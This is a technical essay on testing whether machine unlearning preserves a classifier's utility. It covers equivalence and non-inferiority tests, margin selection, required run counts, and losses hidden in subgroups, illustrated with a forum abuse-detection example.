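An operator who has measured the gap to retraining over several seeds still has to decide whether it is small enough to ignore. A small or noisy experiment can fail to detect serious damage, so a statistically insignificant gap doesn't show that utility was preserved. Tsiolakis and colleagues, for instance, write that an unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set should ideally be "statistically indistinguishable" from the original model's, but a damaging method could meet that criterion in such an experiment.

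### Why a non-significant loss proves little

A significance test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the true difference were zero. With few runs, only large differences are unlikely enough to count as significant. Suppose the gap in F1 has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, where a point is 0.01. The table shows how large the mean loss must be to be significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test.

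| Seeds | Smallest significant mean loss (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.5 |

With three seeds, the test would miss a true loss of 2 points almost three times in four. Using fewer seeds makes a real loss harder to detect, so a researcher who hopes to report "no significant loss" has an incentive to run as few as possible.

The forgetting test in TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning in language models, has this problem. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained one and counts a p-value above 0.05 as a pass. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), the proposed method passed on a small forget set, with p-values of 0.77 and 0.92 for two model sizes. On a forget set five times as large, every method's p-value fell and the proposed method failed. The paper attributes this partly to a harder task and partly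 to the larger sample, which makes any given difference easier to detect.

Overlapping error bars also don't show that utility was preserved. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared eight procedures on the same 200 deletion requests and found that several had overlapping intervals. It cautions that overlap alone establishes "neither statistical equivalence nor the absence of paired differences".

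### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses an *equivalence margin* δ, the largest difference that would not matter, and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. Only data that contradict this assumption count as evidence of equivalence. The approach comes from drug research, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Its usual form, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from Schuirmann's work in the 1980s. Lakens (2017) introduced it to psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*.

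Let Δ be the true mean gap to retraining. TOST tries to reject two null hypotheses:

- Δ ≥ δ, meaning that the unlearned model is worse by at least the margin
- Δ ≤ −δ, meaning that it is better by at least the margin

If n seeds give a mean gap m with standard deviation s, the standard error is SE = s/√n and the test statistics are

t_upper = (δ − m) / SE and t_lower = (m + δ) / SE.

Equivalence holds at the 5% level if both test statistics exceed the one-sided critical value of the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. Running two tests requires no correction because, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, at most one of the null hypotheses can be true, so there is only one chance of wrongly rejecting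 a true one.

A *non-inferiority test* keeps only the test against Δ ≥ δ, so the upper end of the 90% interval must be below δ, but the lower end can be anywhere.

TOST suits the claim that an unlearned model is *similar to* a retrained one, so a model that scores much better fails the test. Non-inferiority suits the claim that it is *not worse*, which is what preserving utility means. The two tests can give different results. In the ten-seed experiments by Andreou and colleagues, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned after one person's data was removed was on average 2.52 points more accurate than a retrained one, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The 90% interval for the gap is −2.58 to −2.46. The fine-tuned model has lost no utility compared with retraining and is non-inferior at any margin, but it is not equivalent at a margin of 2 points.

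### Ten seeds and forty seeds

Suppose the forum's operator measures the gap to retraining for ten seeds and finds a mean loss of 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5/√10, or 0.47. A paired t-test gives t = 1.69 and p = 0.13, so the loss is not statistically significant. The 90% interval is 0.8 ± 1.83 × 0.47, or about −0.1 to 1.7. The interval fits inside a margin of 2 points (TOST p = 0.016) but not inside a margin of 1 point (p = 0.34).

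If the operator runs forty seeds and gets the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error falls to 0.24 and the interval narrows to about 0.4 to 1.2.

| Seeds | 90% interval (points) | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 2 points? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 to 1.7 | No | Yes | Not shown |
| 40 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

The result of the significance test changed although the measured loss stayed the same. With forty seeds, the operator can be confident that unlearning lowers F1 and equally confident that the loss is less than 2 points. Utility is preserved in both cases if 2 points is the right margin, but both results are inconclusive if the margin is 1 point. Showing that the loss exceeds the margin would require the whole interval to lie above it, so failing an equivalence test is not enough.

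*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) compares two learning rates for a language model over 25 matched pairs of runs. On one task, accuracy differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. The difference is clearly real, but it is well within the paper's equivalence margin of 1 point. On another task, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01, so equivalence failed because the upper end exceeded the margin by 0.01 points.

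### An equivalence test in unlearning research

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) applied TOST to unlearning in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They wrote that TOST did not appear to have been used for equivalence claims in this field, where researchers typically judge similarity by inspection.

Habbati and colleagues studied SalUn, a method that trains a model on wrong labels for the forget set but changes only the weights that appear most relevant to that set. To test whether the choice of weights matters, they compared SalUn, which changed half of the weights, with two otherwise identical versions, one that changed a random half and one that changed them all. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they removed each of ten classes in turn from a ResNet-18, using three seeds, and averaged over the seeds to get ten paired observations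 for each dataset.

The outcome was how easily an attacker could recover the forgotten class from the network's internal features, not utility. One measure, prototype recovery, averages the features of five images from the class and counts how many other images of the class can be recognised by their closeness to that average. The other, a linear probe, trains a simple classifier on the features. The margin was 5 percentage points.

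| Data set and measure | Differences between the three versions | TOST p-values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, prototype recovery | up to 0.6 points | below 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | up to 0.2 points | below 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100, prototype recovery | up to 1.9 points | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | up to 0.6 points | below 0.001 |

All of the four rows except the third show equivalence. For the third row, the tests found neither equivalence nor a significant difference, because results varied too much between classes. A paper that relied on significance tests would probably have reported "no difference" for all four rows.

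Model versions can also be equivalent to each other without being equivalent to a retrained model. On CIFAR-10, prototype recovery was about 93% for all three versions and 41.5% for the retrained model.

### A margin from noise or from tolerable errors

Habbati and colleagues based their margin on run-to-run noise. Recovery on CIFAR-10 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points, so they argued that a difference of less than 5 points could not be distinguished from noise. The same reasoning has some appeal for utility. If retraining the forum's classifier with another seed can change F1 by 2 points, an operator who accepts that variation has little reason to object to an average loss of half a point. A noise-based margin also requires no knowledge of how people will use the model.

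But averages can reveal a difference smaller than the noise in single runs. Habbati and colleagues' per-class CIFAR-10 results give a 90% interval of about −1.7 to 0.5 points for SalUn minus the random version. Their experiment could distinguish differences much smaller than 5 points, and the two versions would have counted as equivalent even with a margin of 2. An average loss as large as the noise also matters in practice. If retrained and unlearned F1 scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the unlearned mean is one standard deviation lower, a random unlearned model scores below a random retrained one 76% of the time.

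If the margin is based on a method's own noise, less reliable methods get a wider margin. In the experiments by Lanyon and colleagues, the standard deviation of retain accuracy was about 9.6 points for the corrected version of selective synaptic dampening and 0.4 for UNSIR. Dampening would get a margin about 26 times as wide. If a margin is based on noise, the noise should at least come from the retrained models.

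The alternative is to ask how large a loss would change a decision. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend this kind of question in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* and note that the answer depends on the consequences of acting on the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the differences it considered important were between 30 and 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. Borrowing a margin from another field is risky. Drug regulators accept a generic if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. That rule could allow F1 to fall from 0.80 to almost 0.64.

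A margin of zero doesn't work either, because a method that makes no real difference then passes or fails by chance. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) tested a modified form of repair training and required, among other things, that neither retain nor test accuracy fall below that of ordinary repair training. For one seed, test accuracy was 0.03 points higher but retain accuracy was 0.018 points lower, or about nine images in 50,000, and the method failed.

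It is better to base the margin on utility on the errors that a classifier's users can tolerate than on the standard deviation across runs, because users experience the errors. The standard deviation then determines how many runs the operator needs to test that margin.

### Turning a margin into missed posts and false alarms

Let F be the retrained model's F1, and let D be the number of posts it flags plus the number of posts that are abusive. If unlearning only adds misses, or only adds false alarms, a loss of δ corresponds to

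Extra misses = δD / (2 − F + δ)

Extra false alarms = δD / (F − δ)

Suppose the forum receives 100,000 posts a week, of which 5,000 are abusive. The retrained model misses 1,000 abusive posts and raises 1,000 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.80 and D is 10,000.

| Margin in F1 | Extra missed posts, if all errors are misses | Extra false alarms, if all errors are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83 | 127 |
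| 0.02 | 164 | 256 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 667 |

A margin of 5 points would allow 40% more abuse through. The operator can also choose the margin from the number of extra missed posts the forum can tolerate. If that is at most 50 a week, the margin should be about 0.006. Fewer false alarms can offset extra misses in F1, so an operator who cares mainly about missed abuse should set a margin for recall as well.

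Small losses can also add up. If the forum unlearned every month and lost 1 point each time, every round could pass with a 2-point margin even though F1 fell by 12 points over the year. The operator can prevent this by comparing the current model with one retrained without any of the data removed so far, rather than with last month's model.

### Fixing the margin before the experiment

An analyst who has seen the results can always choose a margin wide enough to give equivalence. In the ten-seed example, any margin above about 1.7 points would do so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls margins derived from the data "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as declarations of equivalence. The operator could say that the data rule out an average loss of more than 1.7 points, but not that the experiment confirmed a loss too small to matter. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and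 post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins chosen after seeing the data, using e-values instead of p-values to measure evidence.

Knopov and Shvai recommend publishing the 90% interval beside the margin so that readers can apply a margin of their own. Testing one method at several margins needs no correction, because any result that passes at a 1-point margin also passes at a 2-point margin.

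Testing several methods requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose a benchmark compares 18 methods, as Cadet and colleagues did, and each method's true utility loss equals the margin. Each still has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^18, or 60%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 18 and require a p-value below 0.0028. The ten-seed result, with p = 0.016 at a margin of 2 points, would pass on its own but not as one of 18. The correction is unnecessary if the researcher claims only that *all* 18 methods preserve utility, because then all of them must pass.

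### How many runs a margin requires

For paired gaps with standard deviation s, the number of seeds needed to show equivalence is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ².

For tests at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero, z₂ is 1.282, so (z₁ + z₂)² is 8.57. For non-inferiority, z₂ falls to 0.842 and (z₁ + z₂)² to 6.18. Halving the margin quadruples the number of seeds needed. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points and includes a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data.

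| Margin (points) | Non-inferiority, true gap 0 | Equivalence, true gap 0 | Either test, true gap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 21 | about 350 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 79 | impossible |

The last column shows why the forty-seed experiment failed at the 1-point margin. When the true loss is close to the margin, only a very large experiment can show that the loss is smaller than the margin. With the forum's margin of 0.6 points, showing non-inferiority would take about 40 seeds even if unlearning caused no loss.

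By the same formula, Habbati and colleagues seem to have underestimated how many classes their inconclusive comparison needed. They estimated roughly 40, given a standard deviation of about 13 points. If that is the standard deviation of the paired differences, showing equivalence within 5 points requires 58 classes, while a single one-sided test would need 42.

Knopov and Shvai show that very small experiments have little chance of establishing equivalence. In an earlier study, Knopov had trained two models with each of two methods and found that their average scores on a ranking measure differed by 0.006. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. In simulations based on the observed variation, even identical methods passed the test only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance of passing would have required 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, or about 42 if the true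 difference was 0.006.

The standard deviation usually has to come from a pilot, and a small pilot often underestimates it. Knopov and Shvai tested this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their training seed. Planning from five pilot runs per method gave a 60% to 66% chance of success instead of the intended 80%. Using the upper 80% confidence limit for the variance raised the chance to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs. For a pilot of five paired gaps, using this limit means multiplying the estimated variance by about 2.4. They advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test.

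They state that the tests carry over to macro F1, but the calculation assumes that averages over runs are roughly normal. Rare failures break this assumption. If one unlearned model in ten collapses, as in one of the fine-tuning experiments by Andreou and colleagues, five seeds will often include no collapse. The remaining scores may then agree so closely that the method passes, even though its true average loss exceeds the margin. An interval over seeds also leaves out the uncertainty from the test set's limited size. On the forum's test set, one extra miss lowers F1 by 1.2 points, twice the margin of 0.6 points. Using that margin would therefore require many more labelled posts as well as more seeds.

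## Losses that an average score hides

A classifier can pass an equivalence test on its average score and still perform much worse for some of its users. Suppose a class with 2% of the test examples falls from an F1 of 0.80 to 0.40 while nine other classes keep their scores. Weighted F1 falls by 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 points, and macro F1 falls by 0.40/10, or 4 points. With a margin of 2 points, weighted F1 would count as preserved and macro F1 would not. If there were 100 classes instead of ten, macro F1 would fall by only 0.4 points, which is also within the margin.

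Macro F1 can also hide losses in groups that are not classes. The forum's abusive posts form one class, but they may be in several languages, and the most common language dominates the class's score. Corizzo and Japkowicz argue that the usual measures for imbalanced data may not be precise enough when a minority class contains common and rare subgroups.

### When one group leaves

Most experiments delete a random sample, which spreads the loss thinly, but real requests cluster. De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, cite a study in which 44.4% of erasure requests to news websites concerned crime or professional wrongdoing. People may also coordinate their requests. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of an authors' guild that votes for all its members to withdraw their novels. In the paper's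 image classification experiments, deletions chosen by each example's estimated contribution to the model's performance did clearly more damage than random ones.

De Min and colleagues measured how unlearning affects a group when some of its images are removed. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on three image data sets, then used unlearning to remove half of one group's training images from each. In CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the group was blond men, who made up about 0.8% of the training data. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and the group was water birds pictured on land. In FairFace, the task was to estimate age, and the group was African Americans aged 20–29. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. SCRUB, the one method not yet described, keeps the model's outputs close to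 the original's on retained images and pushes them away on forgotten ones.

| Test images | Original | Retrained | ℓ1-sparse | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| CelebA, affected group | 40.6 | 34.4 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| Waterbirds, all | 87.7 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds, affected group | 56.6 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
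| FairFace, all | 57.2 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| FairFace, affected group | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 61.3 |

On CelebA, retraining left overall accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on blond men by 6.2 points. The published scores for blond men are all consistent with a test group of 180 images, so the drop would be about 11 more mistakes. Across CelebA's full test set of 19,962 images, 11 mistakes change accuracy by less than 0.06 points.

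An unlearned model's accuracy can also differ from a retrained model's in opposite directions on the affected group and on the whole test set. On Waterbirds, SCRUB was 0.4 points more accurate than retraining overall but 7.7 points less accurate on the affected group. On FairFace, ℓ1-sparse was 10.7 points more accurate than retraining on the affected group. This gain probably reflects incomplete forgetting, because ℓ1-sparse also correctly classified 74.1% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 57.8% for the retrained model.

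Everyone in one of these groups has the same true label, so group accuracy is recall. An F1 score for blond hair among men would also depend on how many men the model wrongly labels as blond. It would fall along with recall only if false positives did not drop enough to offset the loss.

Much of the removal effect came from the group's smaller share of the training data. De Min and colleagues also retrained with the group's remaining images sampled more often to restore its original share. Group accuracy rose to 41.3% on CelebA and 69.6% on FairFace, close to the original models' scores. On Waterbirds it reached only 51.6%, perhaps because the network overfitted the few images left. An operator who would reweight the data when retraining should use the reweighted model as the reference. On CelebA, that raises SalUn's gap for blond men from 3.8 points to 10.7.

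### Fairness after unlearning

An earlier study found much weaker effects. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, trained small neural networks on three sets of personal records:

| Data set | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | High income | Sex, race |
| Bank | 45,211 | Taking up a savings product | Age |
| COMPAS | 7,215 | Reoffending | Sex, race |

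"To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair" compares retraining with two unlearning methods, SISA and AmnesiacML. SISA trains separate models on shards of the data. AmnesiacML stores the parameter changes from each training batch and later subtracts the changes that came from batches containing deleted examples. The experiments delete between 1% and 20% of the data at random, or half of either the privileged or the unprivileged group. The paper uses four fairness measures. Disparate impact divides the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions by the privileged group's. The other three are differences between the two groups in favourable prediction rates, in true positive rates, and in true and false positive rates combined.

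Random deletion had no clear effect on fairness. When the deletions came from one group, the retrained model's fairness changed little. A version of SISA that puts data from people likely to request deletion in the same shards had the best disparate impact in nine of ten comparisons, but the operator must know in advance which group will request deletion. Accuracy and F1 changed by less than 5% throughout.

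Group size may explain much of the difference from the CelebA result. Removing half of a large group in Adult still leaves thousands of examples, whereas CelebA had few blond men to begin with. De Min and colleagues saw this contrast within CelebA when they removed 90% of two groups at once. Accuracy fell by about 20 points for blond men but only slightly for women without blond hair, whose share fell from 44% to 7%.

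A fairness measure can improve because the model got worse for the better-served group. If recall falls from 0.90 to 0.70 for one group and from 0.80 to 0.70 for another, the difference between them disappears even though recall fell for both. A report should therefore give each group's loss alongside any fairness measure.

An average score over groups can rise even when one group's score falls. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort CelebA faces into four categories. They then suppressed the label "young woman" with a method that transfers its numerical representation to the other three labels. The group accuracies below are calculated from the changes and gaps they report for one version of CLIP.

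| Retained group | Before (%) | After (%) | Before–after change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 92.4 | 78.3 | 14.1 |
| Old women | 25.8 | 95.8 | −70.0 |
| Old men | 45.4 | 74.2 | −28.8 |
| Average | 54.5 | 82.8 | −28.2 |

The gain for old women is less impressive than it looks, partly because removing "young woman" leaves the model one fewer wrong label to give them. The model must also give each of the 10,331 young women in the test set some other label. If it called half of them old women, these false positives would limit the F1 for "old woman" to at most 0.41, despite a recall of 96%. Haruna and colleagues edited the classifier without removing training data and had no retrained model for comparison, so their figures show how averages can hide losses but do not measure the utility cost of deletion.

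The study summarises changes in accuracy with the mean absolute shift across retained groups, which counts a gain as heavily as a loss. One method left every retained group at least as accurate as before and still had a shift of 24 points. Reporting the signed change for each group avoids this problem.

*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) examines the same question in models that process both images and text. In one test, the model had to forget 10% of the identities it had learned, and three-quarters of those were men with right-wing political views. Two methods were about equally effective at forgetting, but their fairness scores were 8.15 and 20.22, where lower is better.

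### SISA and rare classes

Sharding can harm rare classes before anyone requests a deletion. Koch and Soll (2023), in *No Matter How You Slice It*, argue that SISA comes at the expense of minority classes. One reason may be that some shards contain no examples of a rare class, so models trained on them have nothing from which to learn it. If a class has 30 training examples and the operator assigns them at random to 20 shards, a given shard receives none with probability (19/20)³⁰, or 21%. If ten of the 30 examples are later deleted, the probability rises to 36%.

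Voting widens the gap between common and rare classes. Suppose five models with independent errors vote on each post. If each model recognises a common type of post 90% of the time, the majority vote recognises it 99% of the time. For a rare type that each model recognises 40% of the time, the figure falls to 32%. Real models share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

The main experiments in *Machine Unlearning*, which introduced SISA, use uniformly distributed unlearning requests, so they do not measure what happens when a small class loses much of its data.

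In *FairSISA*, Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023) trained language models on a task much like the forum's, detecting toxic text in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts. They used one, three, five or seven shards, and compared true and false positive rates between posts that mention religion and posts that do not. They did the same for race. Accuracy fell as the number of shards grew, but the differences between groups showed no such trend. For one of the models, BERT, three shards consistently gave larger differences on religion than a single model did. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no consistent trend in fairness between five and 20 shards.

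Kadhe and colleagues also tried adjusting the predictions to make error rates more equal. They generally got the best balance of accuracy and fairness by adjusting each model's predictions before the vote, and the worst by adjusting only the combined prediction.

### Retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones

Damage could also concentrate on examples that aren't labelled as a group. A network represents similar images in similar ways, so the parameters that help it recognise a forgotten image probably also help it recognise similar retained images. An unlearning method that changes those parameters may make the network worse at recognising both.

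In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 images and chose 5,000 at random to forget. For each forgotten image, they found the retained image of the same class with the most similar internal representation, which gave 4,575 distinct "retain-similar" images. The baseline method finds the parameters that matter most to the forget set, resets up to 30% of the network and retrains that part on the retain set. Their "difference" method first subtracts each parameter's importance to the retain set from its importance to the forget set. The table gives the accuracy gaps to retraining in percentage points.

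| Method | Test set | Whole retain set | Retain-similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Difference, using a sample of the retain set | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The baseline lost less accuracy on the similar images than on the whole retain set, contrary to what the theory predicts. One passage in the paper gives the loss on similar images as 0.49, but that is the figure for the whole retain set. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues explain that the similar images tend to have many near neighbours in the training data, so repair training restores accuracy on them more easily than on unusual images, which have fewer.

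The evidence that protecting shared parameters helps is also mixed. Six of the ten variants tested lost less than the baseline on the similar images, and four lost more. Some of these differences amount to one or two images, and the study used a single retrained model.

Repair training may also hide damage, because it trains the model on the images in the retain-similar set. The forum's operator could instead find the test posts most similar to the deleted ones and compare F1 on those with F1 on the rest. The operator should compute similarity with the original model, so that every method is tested on the same posts.

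The study's per-class results show that each class should be compared with retraining separately. The table gives the difference method's accuracy on four of the ten classes, each with 1,000 test images.

| Class | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | Unlearned (%) | Before–after change | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 78.3 | 67.4 | 68.9 | 9.4 | −1.5 |
| Dog | 84.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 4.0 | −2.2 |
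| Deer | 89.3 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Truck | 93.2 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| All ten | 89.9 | 85.9 | 85.3 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

The F1 score for cats fell the most from the original model. The paper attributes this fall to the unlearning method, but the removal effect accounts for all of it, because the retrained model scored even lower on cats. Part of that effect may come from shorter training, since the retrained model was trained for 35 epochs and the original for 50. The method's largest gap from the retrained model is for deer, at 3.0 points. Even this gap could be noise, because the choice of test images alone gives it a standard error of about 1.6 points if the two models' errors are independent.

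### Equal scores, different predictions

Two models can make different predictions even when their scores are identical in every class. Their *disagreement* is the share of test examples to which they give different labels. If two models are each 90% accurate on 1,000 examples, each makes 100 mistakes. They disagree on no examples if their mistakes are identical, and on 200 if they are never wrong on the same example. Disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates.

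When a class is rare, two models can disagree on a small share of all examples but a large share of those that either model assigns to the class. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 50 of them abusive, and two models each catch 40 of the abusive posts and raise ten false alarms, with no mistakes in common. Both have an F1 of 0.80, and they disagree on 40 of the 1,000 posts, or 4%. But together they flag only 70 posts, and they disagree on 40 of those, or 57%. Replacing one model with the other would change the decisions many users see without changing F1.

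Some disagreement between models is normal. Engineers call changes in predictions between versions of a model *prediction churn*, and *predictive multiplicity* is the existence of equally accurate models that disagree. Models retrained with different seeds also disagree, so their average disagreement can serve as a baseline. If two retrained models disagree on 30 posts on average, an unlearned model that disagrees with a retrained one on 32 is unremarkable. If it disagrees on 50, the unlearning method has probably changed decisions that retraining would not have changed.

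This comparison can miss a difference, however. For a given post, let p be the probability that a retrained model flags it and q the probability that an unlearned model does, taking all randomness in training into account. For independently trained models, the expected disagreements are

- two retrained models: D(R, R′) = 2p(1 − p)
- two unlearned models: D(U, U′) = 2q(1 − q)
- one of each: D(U, R) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

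If p is 0.90 and q is 1, two retrained models disagree 18% of the time, but an unlearned and a retrained model disagree only 10% of the time. The unlearned model seems closer to retraining than retraining is to itself. Including the disagreement between two unlearned models solves this problem:

2·D(U, R) − D(R, R′) − D(U, U′) = 2(p − q)².

The result is zero only when p and q are equal, and its average over the test posts measures excess disagreement. Computing it requires at least two retrained models and two unlearned models from separately trained originals. With more retrained models, the operator can average over all pairs.

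The CIFAR-10 study shows that models with similar accuracy can have quite different outputs. On the 5,000 forgotten images, the difference method's accuracy was within 0.56 points of the retrained model's, but the average KL divergence between their predicted probabilities was 0.395. In a two-class problem, a divergence of that size would arise if one model gave a class 95% and the other gave it 56%. The study had only one retrained model, so we can't tell how much of the divergence ordinary retraining would have produced.

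Disagreement between the retrained and unlearned models doesn't show which one is correct, so it cannot replace F1 as a measure of lost utility. It becomes more informative if the operator counts, for each group, the posts that only the retrained model classifies correctly and the posts that only the unlearned model does.

### Small groups and false alarms

Scores for small groups are noisy, and a long list of them will contain alarming figures by chance. On CelebA, SalUn with reweighting averaged 41.1% accuracy on blond men, and the reweighted retrained model averaged 41.3%. But the absolute difference between them within a run averaged 9.8 points over the three runs, so a single run could easily have shown a large loss or gain.

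Testing many groups makes this worse, just as testing many methods does. If unlearning harms none of 20 groups, and each group's measured loss has a standard error of 5 points, the largest measured loss will average about 9 points.

The operator should report scores for each group as well as the average, and should choose the groups before seeing any results, prioritizing those that requested the most deletions and those that errors would hurt most. Each group needs enough test examples. With ten abusive posts, a recall of 0.80 has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and with 100 posts the standard error falls to 4 points. Labelling extra posts from small groups helps, as long as the operator weights these groups by their true share of posts when computing the overall F1.

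Combining runs with different training seeds, as Lanyon and colleagues recommend, reduces the noise from training but not the noise from having few test posts. Merging small groups narrows the intervals but may hide the loss the operator is looking for.

As with testing several methods, a claim that unlearning harmed a particular group needs a correction for multiple comparisons, but a claim that *every* group passed its non-inferiority test does not. If a search through many groups finds a large loss, retesting with fresh test posts and new training seeds can confirm it. For some small groups, the results will be inconclusive.

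### What a table of groups should contain

The table below gives invented figures by language for a larger test set of the forum's posts, 1,000 of which are abusive. In this example, Polish speakers made most of the deletion requests.

| Language | Abusive training posts, before → after | Abusive test posts | Original F1 | Retrained F1 | Unlearned F1 | Gap to retraining (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
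| English | 4,000 → 3,950 | 800 | 0.81 | 0.805 | 0.80 | 0.005 (−0.005 to 0.015) |
| Spanish | 750 → 700 | 150 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Polish | 250 → 100 | 50 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.24) |
| All | 5,000 → 4,750 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.775 | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.025) |

Overall, unlearning lowers F1 by 1.5 points more than retraining does. On Polish posts, it lowers F1 by 16 points beyond the 8-point drop that retraining would have caused. The Spanish result is inconclusive at a margin of 2 points. The last row uses counts pooled over all posts, because averaging the three F1 scores would give a different figure.

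Each comparison is between scores in the same row. F1 depends on prevalence, so a lower score for Polish than for English may only mean that abuse is rarer in Polish posts. The removal effect and the gap do not have this problem, because all three models classify the same posts.

A full version of the table would also give each model's true positives, false positives and false negatives, the number of training and unlearning seeds, and the worst result among the runs. It should include a column for excess disagreement, since a group can keep its F1 while many of its members receive different decisions. De Min and colleagues assume that the developer knows every example's group, but an operator may know a post's language without knowing its author's ethnicity. The table should list the groups the operator could not score, so that readers do not mistake a missing row for a group without losses.
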